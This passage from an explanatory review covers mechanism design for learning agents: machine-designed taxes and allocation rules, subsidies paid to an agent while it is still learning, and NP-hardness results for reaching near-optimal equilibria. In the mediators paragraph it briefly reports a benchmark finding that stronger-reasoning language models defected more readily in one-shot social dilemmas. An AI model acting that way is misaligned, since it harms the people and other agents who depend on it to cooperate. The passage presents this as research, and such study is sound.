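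The calculation assumes that people know the payoffs and choose their models in equilibrium. A platform would have to remeasure the payoffs whenever models changed, and a platform that sells its own models may not choose the best menu for users. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that intervention can discourage innovation and harm suppliers outside the game, and they argue for research into when it is justified.

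Mediators and contracts could also help deployed agents reach better outcomes. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark that tested repetition, reputation, mediators and binding contracts with language models in social dilemmas. Models with stronger reasoning defected more readily when they played only once, so these mechanisms become more important as models improve.

### Rules designed by machine learning

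In 2020, Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced the AI Economist, which uses machine learning to design income taxes. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while a planning algorithm adjusted tax rates. The workers and the planner both learned by trial and error, so the planner could account for how workers adapted to each tax. Its taxes raised the product of equality and productivity by 16% compared with a tax based on a standard economic formula. This product is a different welfare measure from the sum of payoffs, and the main comparison involved only simulated workers.

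In the 2022 study *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a machine-designed rule with people. Players with unequal amounts of money decided how much to invest in a common fund, and a rule divided the proceeds. The researchers trained an algorithm on simulated players to find a rule that would win a majority vote. Real players preferred this rule to several standard alternatives, including equal shares and shares in proportion to contributions. The rule took account of what fraction of their money people had contributed and gave little to those who contributed hardly anything. But a majority may prefer a rule that costs the minority more than the majority gains, so the winning rule may not maximise total payoffs.

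Later trials with people targeted cooperation and total returns more directly. In 2023, Kevin McKee and colleagues trained an algorithm to recommend which group members to connect in a cooperation game. By the end, people cooperated 77.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% when the connections were fixed. Koster and colleagues reported in 2025 that an algorithm trained to maximise players' total return could sustain a shared resource better than the simpler rules tested. It allocated more generously when the resource was plentiful and temporarily gave less to people who did not contribute. A simpler rule that the researchers based on what the algorithm had learned performed about as well and was more popular.

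All these designs depend on simulated players behaving like the people the rule will govern. If people find a loophole that the simulated players never tried, the rule may perform much worse than expected, so trials with real participants are still needed.

### Paying an agent that is still learning

A designer may also have to set incentives before the agent has learned how to respond to them. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies an authority that pays an agent to change its behaviour while both are still learning.

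Suppose a delivery firm can take a fast route, which earns it 5 but causes 8 in pollution damage, or a clean route, which earns it 2 and causes none. The total is −3 for the fast route and 2 for the clean one. The authority does not know that the firm needs a payment of 3 to switch, but it can find out by trying different amounts. If the firm accepts 4 and refuses 2, the payment it needs is between 2 and 4. If each offer is the midpoint of the remaining range, ten offers narrow an initial range of 0 to 8 to less than 0.01. Each offer has to stay in place for many rounds so that the firm has time to learn its best response.

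In the second phase, the authority uses these estimates to decide which behaviour to pay for. If it pays the firm exactly what a change costs, its own net gain equals the gain in total welfare. For example, it would pay 3, but not 9, to avoid 8 worth of pollution. The authority can therefore maximise welfare by using a standard learning algorithm to maximise its own net payoff. Helou proves that the average welfare loss per episode then falls towards zero.

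The proof assumes that the agent has low regret and that every situation comes up often enough. A firm that understood the procedure might refuse every offer below 7, hoping for a larger payment later. Each refusal of 4 would cost it 1, which counts as regret, so the low-regret assumption rules this out. But regret doesn't include the effect on future offers, and holding out may be the firm's best long-run strategy. Helou cites work on agents that mislead a learning principal in this way, and reports that without some restriction on how the agent responds, the principal's total regret must grow in proportion to time.

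Helou's simulation is simpler than the theorem. An agent could move quickly and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute moderately, or take a detour that reduced pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour raised welfare and lowered pollution. This result shows that a well-chosen subsidy can work on a learning agent, but the simulation does not test the procedure for finding the right payment.

### Why near-optimal equilibria can take so long to learn

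No-regret learners can approach some coarse correlated equilibrium quite quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues asked how many rounds two such learners need to approach one with nearly the highest welfare available.

Players randomise independently within each round, so they can coordinate only through differences between rounds. In the earlier game of chicken, a mediator achieved a total payoff of 10 by choosing with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player yields. Learners could produce the same mix of outcomes with two kinds of round. In two-thirds of the rounds, player 1 yields and player 2 tosses a coin to decide. In the rest, player 1 dares and player 2 yields.

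If each player has n actions, n kinds of round are always enough, one for each of player 1's actions. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a near-optimal record of even n^0.99 rounds is NP-hard when the result has to be very accurate, so no efficient method can do much better in every game unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard if the players know the whole payoff table and plan every round together, so better communication would not solve it. It is also NP-hard if the goal is to maximise the payoff of the worst-off player.

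When less accuracy is required, the number of rounds that ordinary no-regret learning needs grows only with the logarithm of n. Anagnostides and colleagues show that, if the planted clique conjecture is true, finding a near-optimal record this short takes time that grows faster than any fixed power of n. The conjecture is that it is hard to find a group of fully connected points hidden in a large random network.

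These results rule out a learning rule that quickly leads two players to a near-optimal equilibrium in every large game. A shaper may guide its opponent to the better equilibrium of a stag hunt, but no shaping method can do the equivalent quickly in all games. Learning can still work well in particular classes of games, and the smoothness bounds still hold, because they only limit the welfare loss and don't guarantee that players reach the best equilibrium.

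The theorem does not apply to the content-or-discontent rule because the rule's target need not be an equilibrium. With two players and a known payoff table, anyone could find the highest total by checking every cell, but the rule is slow because its players lack that table. Kiremitci and colleagues' method looks only for equilibria in which nobody randomises. These are also easy to find in a table, although a game may have none, or a better equilibrium may require randomisation.

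A mediator that knows the payoffs has an advantage over learners. In a two-player game, it can efficiently compute the best coarse correlated equilibrium and use signals to coordinate the players from the first round, if they trust it enough to commit to following the signals. With many players, even computing that equilibrium is usually NP-hard.

Vouchers, transfers and programs that read each other's code avoid the theorem differently, by changing the game. The right payment makes the clean route at least as profitable for the delivery firm as the fast one, so the firm does not have to find the best of several equilibria. But somebody still has to work out what that payment is and be willing to make it.
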